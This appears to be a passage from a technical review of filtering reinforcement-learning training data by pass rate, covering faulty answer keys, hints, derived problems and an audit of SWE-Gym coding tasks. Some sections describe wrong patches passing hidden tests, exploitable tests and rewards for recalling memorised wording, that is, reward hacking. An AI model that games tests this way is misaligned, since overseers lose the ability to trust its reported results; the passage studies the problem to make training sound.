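Cheng and colleagues dropped items that their strong model never solved in 16 attempts, and items that their weak model solved at least 15 times. They note that a strong model may always fail a question because the question needs extreme numerical precision or outside tools. They were stricter with science questions, because both the data and the model that checked the answers were less reliable. For these, the strong model's pass rate had to exceed the weak model's by at least 50 percentage points. A valid question that the strong model solved seven times out of 16 would therefore be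 dropped even if the weak model never solved it. The filter cut the science set from 31,700 questions to 3,600.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with a 7B model, filtering the mathematics training problems raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 82.3 to 73.1. They attribute both changes to the harder data. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing never-solved problems, because the same filter also removed easy ones.

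*Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) tests the two kinds of removal separately. Dropping only the problems that the starting model always failed raised one of three test scores for a 1.5B model and left the other two unchanged. For a 7B model, it slightly lowered all three. The paper calls the gains from offline filters marginal and suggests that they fade because the filter reflects what the model could do at the start of training.

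The Chinese company DeepSeek used far more attempts to filter one group of tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes generating synthetic tasks for agents, such as planning a trip within a budget, and keeping the 4,417 with a non-zero pass@100, meaning that at least one of 100 attempts passed. DeepSeek states this rule only for this group, which makes up about 5% of the agent tasks it lists, although the rule is sometimes taken as a general policy. Each task already came with a program-written solution that passed the verifier, so the rule probably removed more tasks that were too hard than tasks with impossible tests.

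DeepSeek treated its other tasks differently. For coding tasks taken from real repositories, it checked that the original developers' fix passed the tests. For search questions, it kept only those for which a verification agent confirmed the reference answer and found every candidate answer wrong, so consistent failure was a reason to keep a question once its reference answer had been confirmed.

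### Changes in 2026

*GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports an experiment based on the same idea. A small model first trained on problems of moderate difficulty, then switched to problems with no correct answer in the first eight attempts but at least one in 512. It continued to improve on AIME 2024, while a run that stayed with moderate problems levelled off. An offline filter with eight samples would have removed every problem used in the second stage.

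The developers took these problems only from a pool with verified answers. This precaution matters with 512 attempts because, if guesses match a wrong reference answer once in 200 attempts on average, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 512 will match it.

For *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. This goes further than Mistral's second pass, which used a stronger grader to correct a weaker one's mistakes, because Z.ai treated the weaker model's failure as a reason to choose a problem. The method still relies on the stronger models to show that a problem is solvable, so it excludes valid problems that they can't solve either.

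Other developers have changed less. *Ministral 3* (2026) states that Mistral still uses the Magistral pipeline to remove invalid, incomplete and very easy or very hard problems. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia measured rewards on its data before training the model, but gives no general thresholds. For its competitive programming set, Nvidia dropped problems that the model solved in all eight attempts, and the paper mentions no rule for problems the model never solved. *AgentOmnia* (2026) states that its training set covers pass rates from 0 to 80%.

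Developers who still drop never-solved items now sometimes give faulty data as a reason. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) says that problems strong models never solve "may be impossible to solve". The developers of *LongZero* (2026) had a model write questions about long collections of documents, then inspected the ones it consistently failed. These questions were often defective, for instance because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing. The developers do not report how many were sound.

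The table compares the published rules. The last column gives the chance that a valid item passes at least once if the grader solves it 2% of the time.

| Recipe | Grader used for hard items | Dropped as too hard | Dropped as too easy | Chance of a pass at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral*, second pass | 24B model trained by reinforcement learning | No pass in 16 | High pass rate, no figure given | 28% |
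| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | No pass in 16; stricter for science | Weak model passes at least 15 of 16 | 28% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | No pass in 5 | Small model passes any of 4 | 10% |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, synthetic tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No pass in 100 | No rule given | 87% |
| *GLM-4.5*, second stage | Small experimental model | No pass in 512 | Any pass in 8 | Over 99% |
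| *GLM-5* | Stronger outside models | Outside models cannot solve it | GLM-4.7 solves it more than rarely | Number of attempts not given |

Gao and colleagues were preparing worked solutions for a model to imitate, not problems for reinforcement learning. They could not use a problem for which they had no correct solution, even if the problem was valid, so a small number of attempts was less of a drawback.

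These recipes also seldom state the output limit used for grading, although developers have raised the limits for training. Mistral increased the maximum from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens for Ministral 3 after noticing that many attempts were being cut off, and reports that the extra length let the model finish its reasoning on the hardest problems. Nvidia raised its limit from 80,000 to 128,000 tokens during the training described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). If the limit is lower for grading than for training, the filter could remove hard problems that the model would have had enough tokens to solve during training.

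## MagicBeanStalk: solvable problems among the never-solved

Published recipes seldom include an estimate of how many of the problems they drop as too hard are sound. In October 2026 Lu and colleagues examined some of these problems while developing MagicBeanStalk, a method for writing new training problems based on ones that a model fails. They pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from four open collections, including DAPO's, and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times with a limit of 32,000 tokens. On only 12.2% of the problems did some rollouts pass and others fail. The other 88% or so would give the model no signal under GRPO.

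Most of that 88% was too easy. The model failed all eight rollouts on 6.3% of the problems, or about 4,900, so it must have solved about 81.5% of the problems every time. In this corpus, a filter that drops unanimous groups would remove about 13 always-solved problems for each never-solved one.

Lu and colleagues then compared training sets: a sample of 6,922 problems with the same proportions as the full corpus, the 862 mixed-outcome problems in that sample, and the 696 of those 862 with at least one correct rollout that finished within the training limit of 16,000 tokens. After about one pass through each set, both smaller sets had produced higher average accuracy than the full sample, even though it contains all of their problems. A batch of 32 problems from the full sample would include only about four with mixed rewards.

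The same pattern held in longer runs. Training on the whole corpus raised the average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 62.3, while training on only its mixed-outcome problems raised it to 67.0. Part of the larger gain probably came from learning to finish within 16,000 tokens. When Lu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens at test time, the model trained on the mixed-outcome problems scored 72.0, below the untrained model's 75.9.

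These comparisons provide little evidence about never-solved problems in particular, because the filter removed always-solved problems at the same time. The full sample contained roughly 5,600 always-solved problems and 440 never-solved ones. Removing only the always-solved problems might have produced nearly all of the gain.

### The 98 verified hard problems

Lu and colleagues call a problem "verified hard" if it is solvable but the model fails all eight rollouts, with every rollout ending normally, which excludes problems on which the model merely ran out of tokens. For 98 such problems, a pool of five frontier models produced solutions that matched the reference answer. A model then used each solution to write a simpler problem that needed some of the same reasoning. gpt-oss-120b was given the simpler problem and its worked solution before attempting the original. Another model checked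 that this example did not give away the original's solution.

With this help, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its mean accuracy on them rose from 0% to 46.9%. Chance explains little of the change. In a separate test, the model retried about 1,250 problems that it had failed eight times at 16,000 tokens. With eight new rollouts per problem and no help, it solved 9.5% of the problems at least once, and only 1.7% of the rollouts were correct.

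A filter that drops never-solved problems therefore discards some that are valid and within the model's reach. The test doesn't measure what share of never-solved problems are valid, because Lu and colleagues chose these 98 for having a confirmed answer. If they found them among 100 never-solved problems, nearly all such problems are valid, but if they had to search 1,000, the frontier models could confirm answers to fewer than one in ten.

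Another result from Lu and colleagues may hint that a high share of the never-solved problems are solvable. MagicBeanStalk produced usable new problems from 74.7% of the 1,250 problems above, and it can only start from a solution that matches the reference answer. If Lu and colleagues did not restrict that sample to confirmed problems beforehand, some model could reach the reference answer for at least 74.7% of it. But many of those problems may have gone unsolved only because of the lower token limit.

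Confirming the answers required several models. The best of the five solved only 59 of the 98 problems with one attempt at each. A developer who re-graded the problems with that model alone, as in a simpler version of *Magistral*'s second pass, would have dropped the other 39.

### MATH-Beyond: asking stronger models to confirm the answer

The benchmark *MATH-Beyond* started from the same kind of problem. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) wanted valid problems that small open models fail even with 1,024 attempts, to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. They therefore had to separate hard problems from faulty ones.

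| Step | Rule | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Combine DAPO's dataset with DeepScaleR, another open collection | 53,682 |
| Format | Keep integer answers; drop multiple-choice questions, Chinese text and references to figures | 34,515 |
| Difficulty | Keep problems that a 7B reasoning model fails in all 16 attempts | Not reported |
| Sampling | Keep a random portion of these | Not reported |
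| Answer check | Keep a problem if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reaches the reference answer within two attempts | Not reported |
| Duplicates | Drop problems that appear in standard benchmarks | 184 |
| Final test | Keep problems that at least one of 21 small models fails in all 1,024 attempts | 181 |

Eleven of the 21 models were base models, the usual starting points for further training, and all eleven failed on 41 of the problems.

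The format rules also guard against false negatives. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some answer checkers read only the first boxed answer and missed later corrections, while others rejected "C" because the reference was "C)1000". Such errors can make a solved problem look never-solved.

The surviving problems are not exceptionally difficult. GPT-5 rated their difficulty for humans at a median of 4 out of 10. The base version of Qwen3-8B failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 116 problems. Qwen3-8B itself, which had learned from a stronger model's long solutions, solved 66% of them when given the same number of attempts. So even 1,024 failures are weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable.

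Mayilvahanan and colleagues drew a random portion before checking the answers, and they do not report how many problems failed the check, so 184 is not an estimate of how many never-solved problems are valid.

### When no model confirms the answer

The answer check is more reliable when it accepts a problem than when it rejects one. If a strong model independently reaches an integer reference answer, the problem is probably sound. If it does not, the problem may be faulty or just too hard for that model. *MATH-Beyond* drops the problem in either case, which is reasonable for a benchmark because including one faulty problem does more damage than losing one valid problem, but the same rule would remove the hardest valid problems from a training set.

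The unconfirmed remainder can be large. In the science collection that *Aryabhata 2* describes, gpt-oss-120b failed to match the answer key in five attempts on about 12% of questions. Some of these questions had wrong answer keys, and others were presumably just hard.

A majority vote among the training model's own attempts is a poor substitute for a stronger model. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) reports that the vote was wrong about a third of the time on problems where a 4B model's attempts often disagreed. Developers could set unconfirmed problems aside and test them again when stronger models appear, since a problem that o4-mini-high could not confirm in 2025 may be easy for a later model. They could also look for a human-written solution, which can support a reference answer that no model reaches.

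### Why a valid problem can fail hundreds of times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain with a simple calculation how a model can know every step of a problem and still almost never solve it. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of getting all five right is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%

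At that rate, the model fails all eight attempts 98% of the time, all 128 attempts 73% of the time, and all 1,024 attempts 8% of the time. If training raises its success on each step to 70%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises to about 17%, roughly 70 times as high. Most groups of eight attempts at the problem then have mixed rewards.

Real steps are not fully independent. A model can notice an error and go back, which makes success more likely than the product suggests, and a single misunderstanding can spoil several steps. To test the argument, Wang and colleagues used four artificial systems of algebra. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models had a pass rate of at least 12.5% on 22.6% of the chained tasks that they had failed in all 128 attempts before training.

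A program had generated these tasks and their answers, so all the tasks were valid, including the 77.4% that stayed below the threshold, but a one-time filter would have removed them all.

### Giving hard problems more rollouts

The most direct way to keep a hard problem is to attempt it more often. Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, argue that all-fail groups often result from taking too few samples. They estimate that a model with a 10% pass rate on a problem has about a 19% chance of failing it eight times in a row. The correct figure is 43%, which strengthens their argument.

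In the version that did best in most tests, the model attempts each problem in rounds until it has enough correct and enough incorrect rollouts or reaches a cap of 32. The program then selects four rollouts for the update, half of them correct if possible. A problem with a 2% pass rate has a 48% chance of at least one pass in 32 rollouts, compared with 8% in four. The five-step problem above has only a 7% chance in 32 rollouts.

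With a 1.5B model, this method averaged 47.6 over four sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO averaged 45.3 with four rollouts per problem and 47.3 with 16, and DAPO averaged 45.9. Each training step took 2.8 times as long as a GRPO step with four rollouts per problem. These results do not show that the method works on never-solved problems, because the training set excluded every problem that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. Xiong and colleagues describe those problems as "effectively impossible".

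An unsolvable problem that never passes would use all 32 rollouts each time it came up and leave the model unchanged. A faulty problem that a guess can pass is more harmful, because the extra rollouts make a successful guess more likely. The published formula also divides each advantage by the problem's pass rate, to give more weight to hard problems. One lucky pass in 32 rollouts would therefore get an advantage of 31, compared with 1 for a pass on a problem the model solves half the time.

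### Hints and partial solutions

Another approach makes the problem temporarily easier. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts at each. As a hint, they gave the model the opening of a human-written solution to continue. They tried several lengths for each problem and used the shortest opening that led to at least one success. The training data had equal numbers of problems with and without the hint, so that what the model learned from the hinted versions could carry over to the originals.

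With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with hints solved 42.5% of the hard set. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 32.9%, and the untrained model reached 7.4%, although it had earlier failed each one 128 times. These figures come from the training problems, but accuracy on a separate competition, HMMT 2025, was also higher with hints (37.8%) than with ordinary training (31.0%).

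Adding 256 easier problems to the ordinary training lowered the result on the hard set from 32.9% to 23.8%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of the others. Wang and colleagues' models, by contrast, learned to solve chained tasks by practising easier ones, but those easier tasks were the exact steps that the harder tasks combined. In a small test with one easy and one hard problem, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning.

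Several other methods use hints. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding partial outlines of the reasoning to hard questions and gradually withdrawing them as the model improves. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the openings of correct model-written solutions as hints. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the amount of help for each problem, on the grounds that a model learns most from a group of rollouts when about half of them pass.

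*Teach to Learn* (2026) warns that such training can favour solving problems with hints over solving them without. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or rephrase any part of the hint, it solved more of the hinted problems and fewer of the originals.

The effect of a hint on an unsolvable problem depends on why the problem is unsolvable. Suppose the reference solution for the number of primes below 30 overlooks 2 and gives nine. A competent model working alone answers ten every time and is marked wrong, and under GRPO a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to the update. A model told to continue from "3, 5, 7, 11" may well reach nine, and the update will then reinforce that answer. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method with the same weakness, in which a second model uses the reference solution to write hints for all-fail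 groups.

An incomplete problem can also become solvable when the model is shown the start of its solution. If the solution to the pump problem begins "The tank holds 120 litres", the model can correctly work out that filling it takes 40 minutes. The original problem doesn't give the tank's capacity, so the model can pass it only by guessing or remembering the number. Training on both versions could teach the model to invent missing facts.

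If a problem's solution is right but its final answer was miscopied, a hint makes the model more likely to reach the true answer, which the verifier rejects. When no opening of the solution leads to a success, Qu and colleagues keep the problem and use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution as the hint. A problem with a miscopied answer would then waste rollouts without changing the model, unless a rollout happened to match the wrong answer.

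Faulty items are a greater concern in coding, where Zhang and colleagues found faulty tests in most of the never-solved tasks. A hint taken from the original developers' fix might reveal a function name that the test requires but that is missing from the task statement. The model could then pass even though the task statement is still incomplete.

### Training on easier derived problems

Developers can also leave the hard problem as it is and train on easier ones derived from it. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) examined which derived problems best helped a model with 100 competition problems. Most of the best ones used smaller numbers or considered a special case. For example, a question about tiling a 2-by-40 board might become one about a 2-by-4 board. Few helped by teaching the required technique.

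In MagicBeanStalk, a strong model breaks a confirmed solution into simpler subproblems, and may break those down again. It then writes new variants of the simplest ones and combines them into problems with the same structure as the original. Lu and colleagues keep the problems that gpt-oss-120b solves in some rollouts but not all, if at least one correct rollout finishes within the limit. Training on these problems raised the average over the eight benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8, compared with 67.0 from training on the best filtered part of the original corpus. The trained model also solved 25.0% of the 1,250 original hard problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model.

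MagicBeanStalk discards an original problem if none of its strong models reaches the reference answer, so it avoids most unsolvable problems but also loses valid ones that those models cannot solve. The new problems it generates can also have wrong answers. Three frontier models checked 150 of the generated mathematics problems, and all three rejected the answer to 8% of them. Some of those answers may be right, since the checkers can fail on hard problems. Any that are wrong will contribute gradient at first, because the method keeps a problem only if some of gpt-oss-120b's rollouts match its answer.

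Derived problems can be useful even when their answers are wrong. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a 3B model write problems and answers to train another copy. The first copy was rewarded when the second improved on real problems that the original model had failed 128 times. On hard problems from MATH, a standard collection, training on the generated problems raised single-attempt accuracy to about four times that of direct training, even though most of the generated answers were wrong. They conclude that a clear, well-formed question mattered more than a correct answer.

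The reward favoured generated problems that improved results on real ones. Ordinary datasets have no such check, so wrong reference answers may still do harm there. The check also depends on the real problems being sound. An unsolvable real problem that never passes adds nothing to the reward, but if a guess can match its wrong answer, the first copy could be rewarded for exercises that make that guess more likely.

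## SWE-Gym-Verified: an audit of what a pass-rate filter removes and keeps

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested pass-rate filtering on a set of coding tasks. They searched for tests that reject correct solutions and counted how many of the affected tasks a pass-rate filter would remove. They then trained the same model on the original tasks, on a filtered version and on audited tasks.

### Coding tasks with hidden tests

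*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks from real Python projects. Each task is based on a past change to a public project. Someone reported a problem in an issue, and someone fixed it in a pull request, a proposed code change that usually comes with new tests.

The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It edits the code, and a program then runs tests the agent has not seen. Some of these, the fail-to-pass tests, fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others, the pass-to-pass tests, check that existing features still work. The agent's edits, together called a patch, earn a reward of 1 only if every test passes.

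A task normally enters a collection like SWE-Gym if the original programmers' fix, known as the gold patch, passes the tests and the old code fails them. This shows that at least one patch can earn the reward, but other correct patches may still fail, because the tests were written by someone who already had the fix and may depend on details specific to it. In one task from DVC, a data versioning tool, a test uses a private method and a private flag, neither of which appears in the issue.

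Dropping tasks that the model never solves is an established practice. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which describes a 72B coding model trained partly on SWE-Gym, starts by discarding tasks that the model fails in all 16 rollouts. It later brings back discarded tasks that the model has begun to solve, so tasks with impossible tests would rarely return.

### How the audit worked

After removing duplicates and unusable tasks, Zhang and colleagues had 2,265 left. Two models did most of the auditing: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each with its own company's coding tool. They examined assertions, the individual checks inside a test, in the following steps:

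1. Both models read the issue, the tests, the gold patch and the relevant code. For each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests, they judge whether it could reject a correct patch. They do not see how often any model solves the task.
2. If neither model objects to any assertion, the task is cleared. If either model flags one, each model writes an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the disputed detail.
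3. The models run the tests on these alternatives.
4. The task receives a false-negative verdict if a flagged assertion rejects an alternative that its author, the model, considers a reasonable reading of the issue.

When the ratings disagreed or were uncertain, each model also reviewed the other's fix, and the two debated the case. This happened on 374 tasks, and the debates cleared 171 of them.

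Running the alternative proves that the test rejects it, but a model still has to judge whether it is a reasonable answer to the issue, and sometimes the two models never agreed. For example, an issue in MONAI, a medical imaging library, reports that a conversion function mishandles arrays with no dimensions. The test also checks the plain integer 5. One model judged that the issue was only about arrays. The other judged that a fix that leaves integers broken is incomplete, because the issue names the underlying cause and illustrates it with an integer.

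Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) received a false-negative verdict. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of them.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair many of the affected tasks by adding the missing requirement to the statement. They use "flawed" for tasks with a false-negative verdict that they removed instead of repairing. A flawed task's tests reject at least one reasonable fix, but the task is not necessarily unsolvable in the strict sense, because a patch that happens to match the hidden detail can still pass.

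### How reliable the verdicts are

Two of the researchers labelled 75 assertions by hand without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of the 45 flagged assertions, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code determined what the test required. They agreed on this for all eight assertions from never-solved tasks, but for only 25 of the 37 from tasks the base model sometimes solved. Among the remaining 30 assertions, which came from tasks the audit had kept, one researcher found three such faults and the other found one.

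The verdicts are therefore less certain on sometimes-solved tasks, which a pass-rate filter keeps. If a third of the verdicts on those tasks were wrong, the audit would overstate the number of flawed survivors by about half. The audit probably missed few faults. When 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks went through the full procedure, only two were judged false negatives, and one of those judgments is contested.

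For *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) had two annotators check every SWE-Gym task for mismatches between the issue and the pull request, and the annotators found mismatches in 44.3% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave a false-negative verdict to 82% of the tasks where those annotators had marked tests or patches that go beyond the issue, and to 37% of the others. Agreement was again weaker on sometimes-solved tasks, where the shares were 46% and 25%.

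### Where the errors lie

For training, Zhang and colleagues drew 512 tasks with their original statements and tests. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, had attempted each task eight times. It never solved 77 of them and solved each of the other 435 between one and seven times.

Of the 77 never-solved tasks, 57 (74%) were flawed, compared with 85 (20%) of the 435 sometimes-solved tasks. The gap remains when only the verdicts that both models upheld are counted (68% and 13%). In the larger pool from which the 512 tasks came, the shares are 61% and 21% according to the PAIChecker annotators' labels.

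Tasks with many fail-to-pass tests were more often flawed, presumably because each extra test is another chance to require something the task doesn't state. But the number of tests does not explain why never-solved tasks were flawed more often than sometimes-solved ones. Among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, 62% of the never-solved ones were flawed, compared with 12% of the sometimes-solved ones. Among tasks with four or more, the shares were 83% and 32%.

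A pass rate of zero was a somewhat better sign of a flawed task after more attempts. The base model got 16 further rollouts, with a larger budget, on each never-solved task in the pool. Of the tasks still unsolved after all 24 attempts, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once. About a fifth of the unsolved tasks were therefore not flawed in this sense.

Zhang and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen team had already used an agent to judge each coding task as a whole and found that low quality was more common among tasks that were never solved.

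#### Wrong patches that pass

Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives, this time on the audited tasks they had chosen for training. They collected 1,854 distinct patches from the base model that passed all the tests. A patch counted as a false positive only if both auditing models labelled it wrong and a script confirmed that it had broken something. The script had to produce the same output on the old code and the gold patch but a different output on the suspect patch.

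By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were false positives. Both models labelled about 37% correct, and the remaining 37% were undetermined. The rule misses incomplete fixes, which would make the true share of false positives higher. But when the two researchers checked 15 of the supposed false positives by hand, one judged only 10 wrong and the other only 12.

False positives made up 19% to 36% of the passing patches at every pass count, so selecting tasks of moderate difficulty would not avoid them. They appeared on 224 of the 432 tasks that had any passing patch. On some tasks, every passing patch collected from the model was a false positive. A pass-rate filter keeps such a task because it counts the wrong patches as solutions.

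In a smaller audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), models passed benchmark tasks with exploitable tests 63.5% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% for other tasks. The paper attributes most of the gap to whether a task can be passed at all, since nobody can exploit a test that no patch passes. Whatever the cause, a filter that drops tasks with low pass rates would tend to keep the exploitable ones.

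### The filter as a classifier

If a developer treats a pass rate of zero as a sign of a faulty task, the filter can be scored like any other detector. The table gives counts for the 512 original tasks.

| | Flawed | Not flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped: no pass in eight rollouts | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Kept: one to seven passes | 85 | 350 | 435 |
| Total | 142 | 370 | 512 |

Of the 77 tasks the filter drops, 57 are flawed, a precision of 74%. Those 57 are 40% of the 142 flawed tasks (the recall), so the filter keeps the other 60%.

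The filter dropped few sound tasks here. Seven of the 20 dropped tasks outside the flawed column also had a test that rejected correct fixes, but Zhang and colleagues repaired the task statements. They removed another five for other reasons. That leaves about eight tasks out of 77 that were sound as written but too hard for the base model to solve in eight attempts.

These figures depend on how many never-solved tasks the set contains. Zhang and colleagues fixed their share at 15%, whereas they made up 54% of the pool of 1,413 tasks. In the pool, 71.3% of the never-solved and 18.2% of the sometimes-solved tasks were flawed. The filter's recall there would be

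0.54 × 0.713 / (0.54 × 0.713 + 0.46 × 0.182) ≈ 0.82

or 82%, about twice as high as in the training set. Precision would hardly change. The next table repeats the calculation for other definitions of a faulty task.

| Tasks and definition of a faulty task | Precision | Recall | Faulty share of the tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tasks, flawed | 74% | 40% | 20% |
| 512 tasks, flawed according to both models | 68% | 48% | 13% |
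| 512 tasks, flawed or later repaired | 83% | 34% | 28% |
| Pool of 1,413 tasks, flawed | 71% | 82% | 18% |

Dropping the never-solved tasks lowers the flawed share from 47% to 18% in the pool and from 28% to 20% in the smaller training set. Despite the filter's high recall in the pool, the filtered pool is not much cleaner than the filtered training set. Flawed tasks remain in both because the filter keeps those that the model sometimes passes.

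Precision can be much lower when people have already screened the data. Wang, Xu and He studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks that software engineers had checked for unfair tests and unclear statements. Of these tasks, 34 had not been solved by any of 131 agents on the public leaderboard. They found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 14 of these 34, and in 68 of the full 500. Dropping the 34 would therefore have a precision of 41% and a recall of 21%. The comparison with SWE-Gym is only rough because their definition of a fault is broader in some respects, since it includes gold patches that introduced new bugs.

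### Which errors reach the model

Counting tasks makes the filter look better than it is, because some tasks affect training more than others. Zhang and colleagues trained the base model on the original set in three runs, using a variant of GRPO. Each run had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. Of the 3,840 groups produced, 2,365 contributed a gradient.

The 57 flawed tasks that were never solved supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 21 of the groups that carried gradient. The 85 flawed tasks that were sometimes solved supplied 461 gradient-carrying groups. A filter that dropped the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that came from flawed tasks. The 461 groups it would keep are 19.5% of all gradient-carrying groups in these runs, or 12.2% counting only tasks that both models confirmed as flawed.

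During training, average reward stayed at 0.8% on the never-solved flawed tasks but reached 7.6% on the never-solved tasks in the audited set. The auditing models had not seen any pass rates, so this difference is some evidence that their verdicts are right.

When a rollout does pass one of these tasks, it can teach the model a bad lesson. A task from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, asks for long lists of accounts to be returned in pages. A hidden test checks for the same change to lists of organisational units, which the issue never mentions. In the two runs with detailed test records, 30 of 40 rollouts did what the issue asked and failed only this additional test. Only one rollout passed, and no other rollout had also changed the function that lists organisational units. Four of the five groups left the model unchanged, and the fifth rewarded it for doing more than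 the issue asked.

#### The wording of a warning

A task from pandas, a widely used Python library for data analysis, shows what models are rewarded for when errors survive the filter. The issue is a request to deprecate passing JSON text directly to the function read_json, which means keeping this use working for now but warning people who rely on it. In future, programmers should wrap the text in a StringIO object first. The issue doesn't specify how to phrase the warning.

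The hidden test requires the exact two-sentence wording that the pandas developers chose. Both auditing models wrote correct alternatives that were worded differently, and the test rejected them. The base model passed in two of eight attempts, so a filter that removes never-solved tasks keeps the item.

In one training group of eight rollouts, every rollout added a warning. Two reproduced the official wording and passed, while four others failed only the test that checks the wording. The update therefore made the official wording more likely and the other warnings less likely.

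This task came up six times in the two runs with detailed records. Eight of its 48 rollouts earned the reward, and 15 others failed only the wording test. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check on the text, 11 of those 15 passed. A model is unlikely to produce two specific sentences by chance, so it may have remembered them from the public pandas code. If so, the task rewards recall of the original project, and the statistics don't distinguish that shortcut from an ordinary pass.

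Zhang and colleagues tested how common this is by disabling the disputed assertions and regrading failed rollouts. They could do this cleanly on 20 of the sometimes-solved flawed tasks. On those tasks, 30% of the failed rollouts now passed, and 26 of the 49 groups that produced a gradient included at least one of them. In those 26 groups, the update pushed the model away from at least one patch that had failed only because of a disputed assertion. These patches may still be wrong, since many wrong patches pass the tests.

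### Training with the filter and on audited tasks

The main experiment compares training sets of 512 tasks each. The filtered set replaces the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with 77 more sometimes-solved ones. The replacements include 12 flawed tasks, which brings the number of flawed tasks in the filtered set to 97. The audited set is drawn from SWE-Gym-Verified, the 1,087 tasks that survived the audit. It has as many never-solved tasks as the original set and almost the same average pass rate, and the two sets share 314 tasks.

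Each set had three runs with different random seeds. Zhang and colleagues used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks to choose a checkpoint from each run. They then measured how often a single attempt succeeded on the 397 usable tasks in the rest of SWE-bench Verified and on a revised version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also uses other programming languages. The table gives these success rates as percentages, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

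| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over the base model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Filtered | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | 0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | 3.9 ± 1.2 |

The filtered set did slightly better than the original on one benchmark and worse on the other. Its average depends heavily on one run, which ended 5.7 points below the base model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's. The experiment therefore can't establish that the filter does harm or rule out a modest benefit.

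The advantage of the audited set is better supported. Averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on the audited set gained more than every run on the original set. If the two sets were equally good, this would happen about one time in 20. The audited set's lead over the filtered set is 3.1 points, and it stays at 1.6 or more if any single run is left out. Still, three runs per set is a small sample, and the ranges of the original and audited runs overlap on each benchmark alone.

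The number of gradient-carrying groups does not explain the gain, since they made up 70.8% of groups in the filtered runs, 65.9% in the audited runs and 61.6% in the original runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest two other causes. The first is that about a fifth of the gradient-carrying groups in both the original and the filtered runs came from tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. The second is that the audited set's hard tasks could be solved, so they supplied 6.9% of its gradient-carrying groups, against 2.6% in the original runs and none in the filtered ones. The second cause would mean that dropping hard tasks hurts training, but the experiment cannot separate it from the first.

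The difference between the original and audited sets appeared late in training, so a shorter experiment might have missed it. On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, the model trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the model trained on the audited set ended at 53.0%.

The design limits what the comparison shows about filtering in general. Only 15% of the tasks in the original set were never solved, so the filter had few such tasks to remove. A filter would free far more of each batch on the unmodified pool, where the base model never solved 54% of the tasks. The original set was also cleaner than most raw collections because Zhang and colleagues had excluded defective pull requests and underspecified issues from the pool before sampling. The results also come from one 9B model, one source of tasks and one training recipe.

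Training reward would have been a poor way to identify the better set. It was highest on the filtered tasks, at 60.6%, against 57.8% on the audited tasks and 52.1% on the original ones, but the filtered tasks were easier, and the reward comes from the tests whose correctness is in doubt.

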